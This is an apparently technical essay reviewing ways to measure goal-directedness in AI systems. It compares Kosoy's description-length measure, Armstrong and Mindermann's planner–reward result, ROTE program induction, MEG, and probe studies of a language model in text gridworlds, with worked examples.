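Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that compares the resources needed to compute a policy with those needed to state the goal and beliefs that would explain it, counting computation in both. Kosoy represents a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states. At each step, a logic circuit takes the current state and an input, and produces an action and a new state. A separate program constructs the circuit in advance. This division resembles the one between a trained network and the training run that produced it.

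| Resource | In the formal definition | For a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Length of the program that constructs the circuit | Length of the training program, or of the weights |
| Running time | Size of the circuit | Operations per output |
| Running space | Depth of the circuit, or log of the number of states, whichever is larger | Memory for producing an output |
| Precomputation time | Time the program takes to construct the circuit | Operations in training |
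| Precomputation space | Memory the program needs | Memory in training |

The combined cost *C* is a weighted sum of the five, with logarithms for the two times:

*C* = length + *a* · log(running time) + *b* · (running space) + *c* · log(precomputation time) + *d* · (precomputation space)

The observer chooses the weights *a* to *d*, which are measured in bits, and may set some of them to zero. The observer assigns bits to utility functions and models of the environment in the same way.

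A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and beliefs *Z* such that every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

*C*(π′) ≥ *C*(*U*) + *D*(*Z*₀‖*Z*) + *g*

*g* is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, minus the complexity of the goal and the beliefs, under the interpretation that maximizes this difference. *Z*₀ is a reference prior that gives each environment a weight of 2<sup>−*C*</sup>. *D* is the relative entropy, roughly the number of bits lost by predicting with *Z* when the observations come from *Z*₀. Kosoy included it to prevent contrived beliefs, such as the belief that any departure from π leads to disaster. If *Z* rules out something that *Z*₀ allows, *D* is infinite.

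As written, this penalty for beliefs seems too small. Beliefs that are an even mixture of *Z*₀ and an elaborate story about disaster have a relative entropy of at most 1 bit, however long the story is. Kosoy's later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, fixes this problem by penalizing the length of the program that specifies the beliefs instead.

The contrived utility function *U*π fails because it contains the policy π. It is about as long as π, since evaluating it means running π. The shortest policy that does at least as well as π cannot be longer than π, because π is one of the candidates. That policy's length minus the length of *U*π is therefore about zero or less.

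A commenter doubted that *C*(π) could ever be much greater than *C*(*U*), because any policy is optimal for a reward that checks whether the agent has so far done what the policy would do, so whatever shortens the reward function also shortens the policy. Kosoy replied that this is true of that contrived reward but that other rewards behave differently, which is why they score higher on the measure. Kosoy's answer seems right. A program can recover the policy from the contrived reward by trying each available action and seeing which one is rewarded. Recovering a policy from "win at go" requires a search through possible games, and *C* counts the computation used in that search.

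### A maze in which the search is expensive

Suppose a robot enters one of 1,000 mazes and reads the maze's number at the entrance. Each maze has 30 forks, and only one sequence of left and right turns leads to the exit. A 100-bit rule determines whether a given route through a given maze is correct, but there is no faster way to find the correct route than to try all of them, about a billion per maze. The robot always takes the correct route. Its goal, to reach the exit, takes 10 bits to describe, and a planner that tries every route takes 200 bits. Checking a route counts as one step, and memory use isn't counted.

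A programmer can produce this behaviour by listing all 1,000 routes in the program, by having the robot search when it enters a maze, or by having the program search beforehand and build the answers into the circuit.

| Method | Length | Log of running time | Log of precomputation time | Cost if time has price 1 | Cost if time has price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of routes | 30,000 | 15 | 15 | 30,030 | 30,300 |
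| Search on entering | 310 | 30 | 30 | 370 | 910 |
| Search beforehand | 310 | 15 | 40 | 365 | 860 |

The goal and the rule together take 110 bits. If computation has zero weight, the policy with the lowest total (length plus weighted computation) takes 310 bits, and the difference is 200 bits, again the length of the planner. At a weight of 1 the difference rises to 255 bits, of which only 55 come from computation, and at a weight of 10 it rises to 750. The list of routes has the lowest total only at weights above about 1,190. The robot's *g* is at least the difference between the policy's total and the 110 bits, provided that no other policy has a lower total.

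The difference would disappear if the mazes were easy. If turning left at every fork always led to the exit, a policy of perhaps 20 bits would do as well as the robot, and the goal would explain nothing because it would take more bits to describe than the behaviour. A high *g* therefore requires a goal that is short to state and hard to achieve, which is narrower than the notion of agency in the gridworld tests. A triangle that walks straight to a balloon has a goal, but it would not have a high *g*, because a short, fast program can find the way there.

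### The version without computing costs

Kosoy at first thought that the measure had to account for computational resources, because any agent could be rewritten as a device that combines the goal, the beliefs and a planner, so *g* could never exceed the planner's length. Kosoy later corrected this, because the argument assumes that a program can contain the beliefs. Solomonoff's prior is a mixture of computable hypotheses, but the mixture itself is uncomputable, so programs can only approximate optimal behavior under it. The shortest policy that does as well as a given one may then be far longer than the goal.

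In the 2023 version, Kosoy therefore uses plain Kolmogorov complexity:

*g*(π) = max over *U*, *M* of [ min *K*(π′) − *K*(*U*, *M*) ]

The minimum is over all policies that do at least as well as π, and *M* is the universal computer that defines the prior. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent, has infinite *g*. For a computable policy, *g* is at most about *K*(π), so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* interprets *g* as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Measuring *K* in a different language changes *g* only by a constant, but that constant could easily be larger than the few hundred bits in the maze example.

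Another commenter pointed out that this version has a weakness because programs that explicitly optimise are short. A fixed algorithm can approximate AIXI given a number that limits its computing time, and a rapidly growing function can specify an enormous limit in very few bits. The resulting policy would be an extremely strong optimiser, but its program would be only slightly longer than its utility function, so its *g* might be small. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy agreed that this was important, called the unbounded version only a toy model, and referred back to the version that penalises computation. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore enough to define *g*, but a realistic measure must also penalise computation.

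### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

So far the planner has been fixed and only the goal has varied. Armstrong and Mindermann studied the case where both are unknown in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Because people make systematic mistakes, the observer has to infer how they plan as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so more observation cannot help. A planner is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner–reward pair is compatible with the behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, returns the observed policy.

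Without further assumptions, every reward function is possible, because some planner ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three degenerate pairs are always among the simplest:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does;
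- an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function negated.

The proof resembles the rewriting argument. Applying the planner in the simplest compatible pair to its reward gives the observed policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair in any language that expresses these steps briefly. The zero-reward pair is in effect the device hypothesis, and the greedy pair is the agent with the contrived goal.

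For any compatible pair of planner and reward, one can also negate the reward and use a planner that negates its input before planning. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by a few bits at most. The robot in the maze might want to reach the exit and plan perfectly, or want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible, and simplicity doesn't favour either description. The 2018 gridworld test allows a similar reversal because it averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. If a triangle always moved away from the red balloon, the test would have an agent account of it with red as its goal and an error rate near 1, and this account would be shorter than the plain list of its moves.

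Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the case. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself consist of that person's real goals and way of planning, which would make the reasonable pair about as short as the degenerate ones. Simplicity still could not single it out, and the result about reversed goals would still hold.

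Penalising running time doesn't change this. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann replace Kolmogorov complexity with Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to program length, and then with a measure that adds the running time itself. The zero-reward pair runs as fast as the policy. The greedy pair would normally run the policy once for every possible action, but a planner with access to the reward function's code can detect that the reward is defined by the policy and run the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, also fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part.

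They conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation, and that an inference method needs some too. Looking inside the system may also help. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want the money and have judged the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confident play that he has a better hand. Her action is the same either way, but the algorithms that produce it compute different things. An observer who reads the algorithm still has to know that a variable labelled as an estimate of the cards actually estimates them.

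### Kosoy's reply

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explicitly disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, arguing that behaviour alone can reveal a utility function if the policy is sufficiently agentic. Kosoy's candidates for that function are those that come closest to the maximum in the definition of *g*. This excludes the contrived goal, for the reason already given, and also the reversed goal. If the maze robot's goal were to avoid the exit, it would be doing as badly as possible. Every policy, including "always turn left", would then do at least as well, and the difference would be negative.

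The two results are compatible because they choose between interpretations in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary and minimise the total description length. Kosoy assumes that the system at least approximately maximises expected utility, and chooses the goal that gives the largest difference between the description length of the behaviour and that of the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must add an assumption about rationality, and Kosoy's assumption about expected utility is one of this kind. A description-length test of agency can reasonably make it, because the agent hypothesis already includes a planner that pursues the goal, but the assumption doesn't come from the data.

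The inferred goal also might not be unique. Kosoy accepts that any utility function assigned to a rock would be arbitrary, but expects the inferred goal to become stable as *g* grows. Kosoy originally conjectured that if two utility functions give AIXI the same policy, then near any given history each is a rescaled version of the other. After a reader asked about changing the utility of outcomes that the policy never brings about, Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated, because the policy remains optimal if the utility is set to zero after some action it never takes. Other versions of the conjecture may be true. Kosoy also expects the inference to be accurate only in the limit of very large *g*, where the system is already acting optimally.

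### Which parts of *g* anyone could estimate

For a real network, computing time and memory are the easiest terms to estimate, because developers know roughly how many operations training took, how many the network needs for each output, and how much memory both require. The 30 hours of training for a CoinRun network come to about 10¹⁸ operations at ten trillion per second, or 60 bits on the logarithmic scale. A training run a million times larger would come to 80 bits. A list of weights can take millions of bits, so program length dominates the total unless the observer penalizes computing time very heavily.

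We can find only upper bounds on program length, such as the size of the compressed weights or of the training program with its random seed and data. Codes that also limit decoding time can provide such bounds for real networks. Adding a term for computation to any of these bounds gives an upper bound on *g*, because the network is itself one of the policies that perform as well as it does.

An observer can write down a utility function for a particular goal and count its bits. In Kosoy's definition, the function has to take the system's own observations and actions as input, so for CoinRun it would have to recognise a coin in an image. With a simulator, the observer can also estimate how much utility the network achieves by running the network many times.

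Nobody can compute the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the network being tested, or search all utility functions and beliefs for the best interpretation. A search for simple policies may miss the simplest and so overestimate *g*, while a search for goals may miss the best one and so underestimate it. A practical substitute would be to choose one goal and train smaller networks to pursue it. If a much simpler network did as well as the original, the observer could rule out a high *g* for that goal. If none did, *g* might still be low, because the training method might have failed to find such a network.

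## Short programs as rival explanations of behaviour

The devices in the gridworld tests were too simple to plan, while a general-purpose language includes devices that plan perfectly. The most developed attempt at something in between comes from research on predicting people and robots. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), which explains an observed sequence of actions with short Python programs. ROTE is based on the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script. Such a script is a device hypothesis. For example, an observer can use the rule "wait for the green light, then go" to predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing without knowing where the pedestrian is heading.

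Python can express any computable device, so in principle it has all the problems of a general-purpose language. In practice, however, ROTE searches only the few programs that a language model writes for the trajectory in question.

### How ROTE finds a program

ROTE gives a language model a behaviour log, typically of 20 steps, along with the current observation and a description of the environment. The model writes a Python program that returns an action for any observation. It is prompted to write short, fast code in the form of a finite-state machine, a program that switches between a few internal states such as "searching" and "carrying". ROTE collects 30 programs this way.

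Each program then runs through the log. The programs are meant to be deterministic, so ROTE adds an error rate ε, as the gridworld tests did for agents. With six possible actions, each wrong one has probability ε/5, and a program λ that gets *k* of *T* actions right has the weight

*p*(λ) · (1 − ε)^*k* · (ε/5)^(*T* − *k*)

where *p*(λ) is its prior. ROTE refines the set of programs by Sequential Monte Carlo, a method that keeps a collection of weighted guesses and replaces the bad ones. Here it discards any program that predicted none of the 20 actions correctly and asks the language model for another, at most twice. Jha and colleagues found that this helped when there were few programs and mattered less as the number grew. To predict the next action, the programs vote in proportion to their weights.

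### What the prior measures

Jha and colleagues justify a preference for short programs by appeal to Solomonoff, and they instruct the language model to be concise. But the algorithm in their appendix never counts characters or lines. The prior is the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the program:

*p*(λ) = ∏ *p*(token *n* | log, current observation, environment, earlier tokens)

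ROTE then rescales the priors of all the candidates to add up to 1. The appendix states that program length does not explicitly enter the likelihood either, but reports that higher accuracy went with shorter programs.

The negative logarithm of this product is a code length in bits, and *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes using language models in this way as a computable upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. A program of 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 71 percent each takes about 500 bits. Predictable tokens add almost no bits, so a long program full of standard phrases can take fewer bits than a short one with unusual constants. The bound holds only for a receiver who has the same language model and prompt. This makes ROTE's prior unsuitable for a description-length test, because its prompt contains the log that the program is supposed to describe.

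Suppose the language model writes a program that lists the 20 observed actions. With six possibilities for each action, a plain list takes 52 bits. If the model copies each action from the prompt with a probability of 95 percent, the list takes only 1.5 bits, and the program fits the log perfectly but explains nothing. This does little harm in ROTE, whose purpose is to predict later actions. A test of agency would have to score each program again with a prompt that describes the environment but leaves out the log, which takes little computation.

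The printed algorithm also penalises improbable programs twice, because the language model rarely generates them and ROTE gives them a low weight when it does. A test that picks the program with the shortest total description among those found avoids this double penalty.

### How well the programs predict

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated environments. One, Construction, is a 10 by 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent can move in four directions, stay put or interact with a block. The researchers wrote ten finite-state machines by hand and recorded 100 trajectories of 50 steps from each, giving 50,000 state-action pairs. Most of the machines follow a fixed pattern, such as going left until they hit a wall and then right. Three use A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, for example to fetch a green block and carry it towards a corner.

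Partnr is a household simulator in which agents run by language models do chores such as clearing toys from a bedroom. There, ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools, such as "navigate" or "pick", the agent would use next, but not what the agent would use it on.

In the human study, ten people acted out the ten scripts in Construction without seeing the code, with 30 actions per person for each script. Another 25 people watched trajectories and predicted the next five actions.

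Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a network to imitate recorded actions. Direct prompting asks a language model for the next action. The third method, from *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), has a language model propose goals and beliefs and then works out which actions would follow from them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the methods that use a language model, with the best result from three small models in each case. (ROTE's figure is also the best of four variants.)

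| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Direct prompting | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in Construction, ten actions ahead | 52.2 | 34.0 | 20.2 |
| People in Construction, ten actions ahead | 32.9 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Language-model agents in Partnr, next tool | 53.7 | 33.3 | 5.0 |

ROTE also did significantly better than behaviour cloning in all three settings. On average, it did not differ significantly from the human predictors, although the humans had seen three extra trajectories of the agent beforehand. But when predicting people's behaviour, ROTE did better than humans on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", and much worse on goal-directed tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

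ROTE can use up to 60,000 tokens to write 30 programs, so it is slower than behaviour cloning or direct prompting for a single prediction. Each further prediction only requires running the code, whereas the other two methods that use a language model must generate new text each time. Over 30 predictions, ROTE's computing time grew orders of magnitude more slowly. The programs can also be reused in other environments. After watching an agent for 20 steps in one environment, ROTE predicted its actions in a different one better than the other methods did, though less accurately than in the original.

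### Why beating AutoToM is not yet evidence for devices

ROTE's lead over AutoToM is weak evidence about whether the agents in these experiments had goals or are better described as devices. AutoToM's accuracy was exactly zero with two of the three language models. Guessing among the six possible actions would be right 17 percent of the time, so the method probably failed to work properly with models of this size.

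The comparison also measures accuracy and doesn't count the bits in either account. Roughly converting an accuracy of 52.2 percent into bits, with ε set to match, gives an average of 2.11 bits per action, compared with 2.58 in a plain list, a saving of 0.48 bits. If a single 500-bit program predicted as well as ROTE's vote, it would give a shorter description than the plain list only after about 1,050 actions, and ROTE is given 20. The 5,000 recorded actions of one scripted agent would be enough. For human players the saving is 0.11 bits per action, or 34 bits over the 300 actions recorded for each script, so a 500-bit program would make the description much longer than the plain list.

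A fair test must treat the assumptions of both accounts alike. ROTE's programs can use Python's built-in functions and a complete list of where the walls and blocks are. AutoToM relies on a model of the environment and a planning procedure. The observer can either leave the map, the programming language and a planner out of the bit count for both accounts, or include them for both. If the observer counts the planner only for the agent account, the device account gains an advantage equal to the planner's length. In the gridworld tests, the agent account had the advantage instead.

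Even a fair win for ROTE would leave the main question open, because its programs can contain agents. One of Jha and colleagues' own scripted agents, a machine that fetches green blocks, is a Python program of the kind ROTE looks for, yet it specifies a target and searches for a path to it. If ROTE found that program, the "device" account would have won by describing an agent. When the device language can express such programs, the observer has to check whether the shortest program includes a goal and a planner.

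It is easier to check for a goal in readable code than in network weights. A program has a goal in the relevant sense if one part names a target and another part works out actions from the target and a model of the environment. One check is to edit the target. Changing "green" to "blue" in the fetching program produces sensible routes to blue blocks, whereas changing "left" to "right" in a patrol program only changes a direction. One of the ten machines is a borderline case. It visits a green, a blue and a purple block in turn by always reducing its distance to the next one, so it has targets but hardly plans. The observer can compare the shortest program that passes the check with the shortest that fails it, and the difference in bits is the evidence for agency.

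### Two programs for one trajectory

Suppose a robot stands at the end of a corridor that runs right, then down, then left to a green block. The robot moves six steps right, five down and three left, then picks up the block. A plain list of these 15 actions takes 38.8 bits.

The programs below use a code like the one in *The KoLMogorov Test*, in which Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compress data by writing short programs. In one version of their code, a line's length is the logarithm of the number of available functions plus the bits needed for the line's arguments. In their example, a six-line program of 320 bits reproduces a sequence of 74 bytes (592 bits). For the robot, we assume a language with 16 instructions, so naming one takes 4 bits. A direction takes another 2 bits, and a condition or type of object takes 3.

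| Fixed rules | Bits | Goal and search | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| go right until blocked | 9 | set the target to the green block | 7 |
| go down until blocked | 9 | follow the shortest path to the target | 4 |
| go left until on a block | 9 | pick up | 4 |
| pick up | 4 | end | 4 |
| end | 4 | | |
| **Total** | **35** | **Total** | **19** |

Both programs predict every action correctly, so encoding the log with an error rate of 5 percent adds 1.1 bits to each. The program with a goal is 16 bits shorter, but only because the language has an instruction for finding the shortest path. Without it, the programmer would have to write code that keeps a queue of squares, looks at the neighbours of each, skips walls and squares already seen, and traces the route back from the target. This code would take about 12 lines of 10 bits each, bringing the program to 135 bits, which is 100 more than the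 program with fixed rules.

A longer log can reverse the result again. If the robot fetches green blocks from ten corridors with different turns, ten lists of rules this long take 350 bits, while the program with the search still takes 135 bits.

Using the language model's own probabilities as the code would give another answer. Public code contains many copies of A*, so a model trained on it can predict most of the algorithm's text from the first line. A standard planner might therefore take far fewer bits to encode than its length suggests, which favours accounts of behaviour that include goals. Yoran and colleagues likewise found that the choice of code had a large effect on compression.

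### Programs fitted to language models

Most agents in ROTE's gridworld were scripted, but researchers have since fitted programs to the behaviour of much larger networks. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied repeated games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots. They used 129,087 choices by 411 people and collected 90,000 choices from each of four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, then searched for Python programs that predicted the choices.

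The score rewarded accurate prediction and low Halstead effort, an estimate of how hard code is to understand, based on its operators and operands. Wang and colleagues picked the simplest of the programs whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best. The programs picked for people and for all four language models each contained a table of values learned from past rewards and a model of the opponent, used to forecast its next move. The opponent models differed in size. The one for people tracked only how often the opponent made each move, while the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the opponent's previous move.

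The simplest good programs therefore look somewhat like agents, with rewards to pursue and a one-step plan for getting them. The search didn't require either feature, but it wasn't neutral, because every program received each round's reward as an input and the language model that wrote the code could draw on existing theories of how people learn in games. A test of agency would also need to find the best program without learned values and compare the two lengths. Wang and colleagues regard the programs as hypotheses and don't claim that they describe the true mechanism. Establishing that would require examining the networks' internals.

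Their rule for choosing the simplest program also differs from a two-part code. If a program gives the average choice a probability of 0.5, raising that probability by 0.005 saves about 0.014 bits per choice, or 1,300 bits over 90,000 choices. A two-part code would accept a considerably more complex program for that saving.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that could explain wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In these puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly. The method reproduced 49 percent of the human errors they considered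 and 51 to 63 percent of the errors of two language models, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. It typically found two different programs for each human error it could reproduce, so a single answer is often too little evidence to identify one rule. A mixture code would therefore suit such data better than a two-part code.

Programs can also substitute for trained game-playing networks, and *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) lists several earlier attempts at this. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Stanford students Tey and Jiang found a three-condition rule that matched 87 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations on whether to buy a house.

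### How a better search can reverse the result

All these methods return the best program they found, so the lengths compared are only upper bounds. A more thorough search can increase or reduce one explanation's lead over another.

The robot in the corridors is an example. With ten corridors, the program with a goal and a written-out search took 135 bits and the lists of fixed rules took 350. A more inventive programmer might notice that the robot never has to choose a route, and write this instead:

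| Corridor rule | Bits |
|---|---|
| repeat until on a block | 7 |
| if blocked, turn to the open side | 7 |
| step forward | 4 |
| end of loop | 4 |
| pick up | 4 |
| end | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

This program fits any corridor without junctions, and it does not refer to the green block or do any planning. The fixed-rule description is now 105 bits shorter than the goal-based one, though the robot's behaviour is the same as before. For the goal-based description to be competitive again, the observer would have to record the robot in mazes with junctions, where the corridor rule fails.

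The same thing happened in ROTE's results when Jha and colleagues changed the language model that writes the programs. On Partnr, with a DeepSeek model specialised in code, ROTE predicted 53.7 percent of the tools correctly and direct prompting 11.3 percent. With a general-purpose DeepSeek model of the same size, ROTE reached at most 11.4 percent and direct prompting 33.3 percent. Someone who had tried only the second model would have concluded that short programs explain the same agents badly. One of the published sample programs for Construction, written for an agent in the scripted dataset, moves at random between unblocked squares, so it is clearly far from the best available description of that agent.

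Brute-force search doesn't solve the problem. LeGris and colleagues tried all of the more than 16 million possible single-line edits to their correct programs for one set of puzzles, and reproduced 25.8 percent of the human errors. The language model reproduced about twice as many because it could propose several edits at once, and with only 15 attempts per answer it found 89 percent of the matches from the exhaustive search. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why blind search takes so many attempts. When a search method's only feedback on a program is how much of the data it reproduces, the structure built into the search plus the logarithm of the remaining work must come to at least a fixed fraction of the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a 300-bit program therefore takes an enormous number of attempts unless a good deal of information about what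 such programs look like is already built into the method. Language models get that information from their training, and they can also process the log before they propose a program.

Language models have also become much better at writing programs. ROTE used models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software without seeing its source code, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The model may have seen the original code in training, and the benchmark requires a working program, not the shortest one. Even so, it would probably find shorter and more accurate programs for ROTE's agents than the models of 2025 did.

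Researchers can limit the problem by giving both accounts the same language model and the same number of attempts, then repeating the search with a stronger model to see whether the same account still comes out ahead. They can also test the search on systems with known source code, such as Jha and colleagues' ten machines, where a good search should find a program no longer than the original. If the search regularly misses the planners in the three machines that use A*, its failure to find a planner in a trained network is very little evidence that the network lacks one.

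## Tests that score only the goal hypothesis

Because good devices are hard to find, several research groups have left out the device hypothesis and measured only how well a goal accounts for behaviour. Their measures can be applied to systems for which nobody can write a good device, including language models. They can't show that a goal explains the behaviour better than a simple mechanism would, because they don't score one.

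### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is the number of nats by which a goal improves the prediction of a system's actions over uniform guessing. To get predictions from a goal, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. MEG is the score of the best predictor in this set:

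MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action | situation) − log 1/*n* ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, *n* is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the real policy π does.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and makes one move. If it always moves towards the cheese, the goal predicts the move with certainty, while a random guess has a log loss of ln 2 nats, so MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. If it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69 nats, because its moves are just as predictable.

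When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the most random policies choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's value and β measures how reliably the system picks better actions. The algorithm starts with some β, works out the values backwards from the last step, and compares the model policy's utility with the real system's. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers it otherwise, until the two utilities match. When the goal is unknown, a neural network assigns a utility to each state, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. This search can stop at a goal that isn't the best one, so it gives only a lower bound.

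MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind sometimes blows the agent one square towards the cliff. They computed MEG for optimal policies as they enlarged the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the best goal found (nats) |
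|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The middle column mostly falls as the goal grows, because a larger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its moves better than the full goal does. In the first row, the search did slightly worse on average than the true reward, so the search evidently missed a better goal.

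In a second experiment, when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, MEG for the true reward was only 2.4 nats, while the best goal found still scored 26.1. The noise model probably explains the difference. Under exp(β*Q*), a step over the cliff should be much rarer than a harmless detour, but this agent made both mistakes equally often. Orseau and colleagues' rule, which treats all mistakes alike, would have fitted this agent well.

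### A reflex with the highest possible score

Suppose a robot starts at the right-hand end of a row in an open 11-by-11 grid and moves left ten times. The goal "be on the leftmost square of this row after ten moves" makes each of these moves the only optimal one. MEG is therefore 10 · ln 4, or 13.9 nats, the maximum for ten moves with four options each. A robot that follows the only ten-move route through a maze to its exit gets the same score.

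Scoring a device hypothesis as well, here the rule "always go left", separates the two cases. Listing ten moves takes 20 bits. Naming one of the 121 squares as the goal takes 6.9 bits, not counting the map and planner, and stating the rule takes 2. In the open grid, the rule is the shortest description by 4.9 bits. In the maze, no fixed direction fits the moves, so the goal gives the shortest description.

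The observer might broaden the goal to "be in the leftmost column", which also fits runs from other starting points. But once the robot reaches the wall, moving up, moving down and pushing against the wall all satisfy this goal equally well. If the robot pushes left for another ten moves, the goal account needs 15.8 bits to describe them and the reflex account needs none. This evidence against the goal lowers the MEG per move, but the score cannot fall below zero.

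MacDermott and colleagues recognise that contrived goals can reward a policy's own actions, so they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. They suggest defining goals over other variables, such as the robot's position. This doesn't always help. With the reflex, for example, the robot's positions reveal its moves. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, but don't do it.

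Such a penalty would have mattered in CliffWorld. A utility for each of 40 squares, at 8 bits each, takes 320 bits to describe. The highest score in the right-hand column corresponds to a saving of 51 bits per run, so the total saving would exceed the length of the goal's description after seven runs. A table with one of four moves for each square takes only 80 bits and, if the policy depends only on the square, would reach that point after two runs.

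### A language model in text gridworlds

The best-documented case of a language model with one stated goal comes from Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a grid written in symbols (# for a wall, A for the agent, G for the goal) and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid and reasoned before choosing each move.

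The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side, and each had one of six wall densities, from an open field to a maze without loops. Ten grids for each combination of size and density, with 10 trajectories per grid, gave 300 grids and 3,000 trajectories. Arghal and colleagues scored each move by whether it lay on a shortest path. Accuracy fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent in open fields to 66.6 percent in mazes.

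They also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy or success, so they conclude that the model responds to the task and not to accidents of layout. The test is weaker than it looks because it compares averages over whole sets of grids. If starts and goals are scattered evenly, a robot that always goes left does better on some grids after a rotation and worse on others, so its average hardly changes. The model's high accuracy itself rules out such a robot.

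Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trajectories. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of trajectories, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys usually help players progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at length how keys and doors work even when there was no door.

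### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact about the world from a network's internal activations. One probe predicted the content of each square, producing a map of what the model might believe. It was right for about 70 percent of squares. Its best accuracy was 75.7 percent, on grids where a linear probe reached only 39.1 percent. It identified walls poorly, but the predicted positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

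The maps could explain bad moves, since a move may be wrong on the real grid but right on the grid as the model represents it.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Wrong moves that the decoded map makes optimal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94.6 | none to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
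| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

Arghal and colleagues read the last column as evidence that many failures come from blurred beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the decoded map is a worse code for the moves than the real map, which predicts them better at every density but one. In a maze, a map that pointed in a random direction would make about a quarter of the wrong moves count as optimal, so 37.4 percent is not much. Allowing several candidate positions in the probe's output raised the match, but it also makes more moves count as optimal, so each prediction is less informative. An account based on these maps would also have to include the probe, whose first layer alone has almost three million weights.

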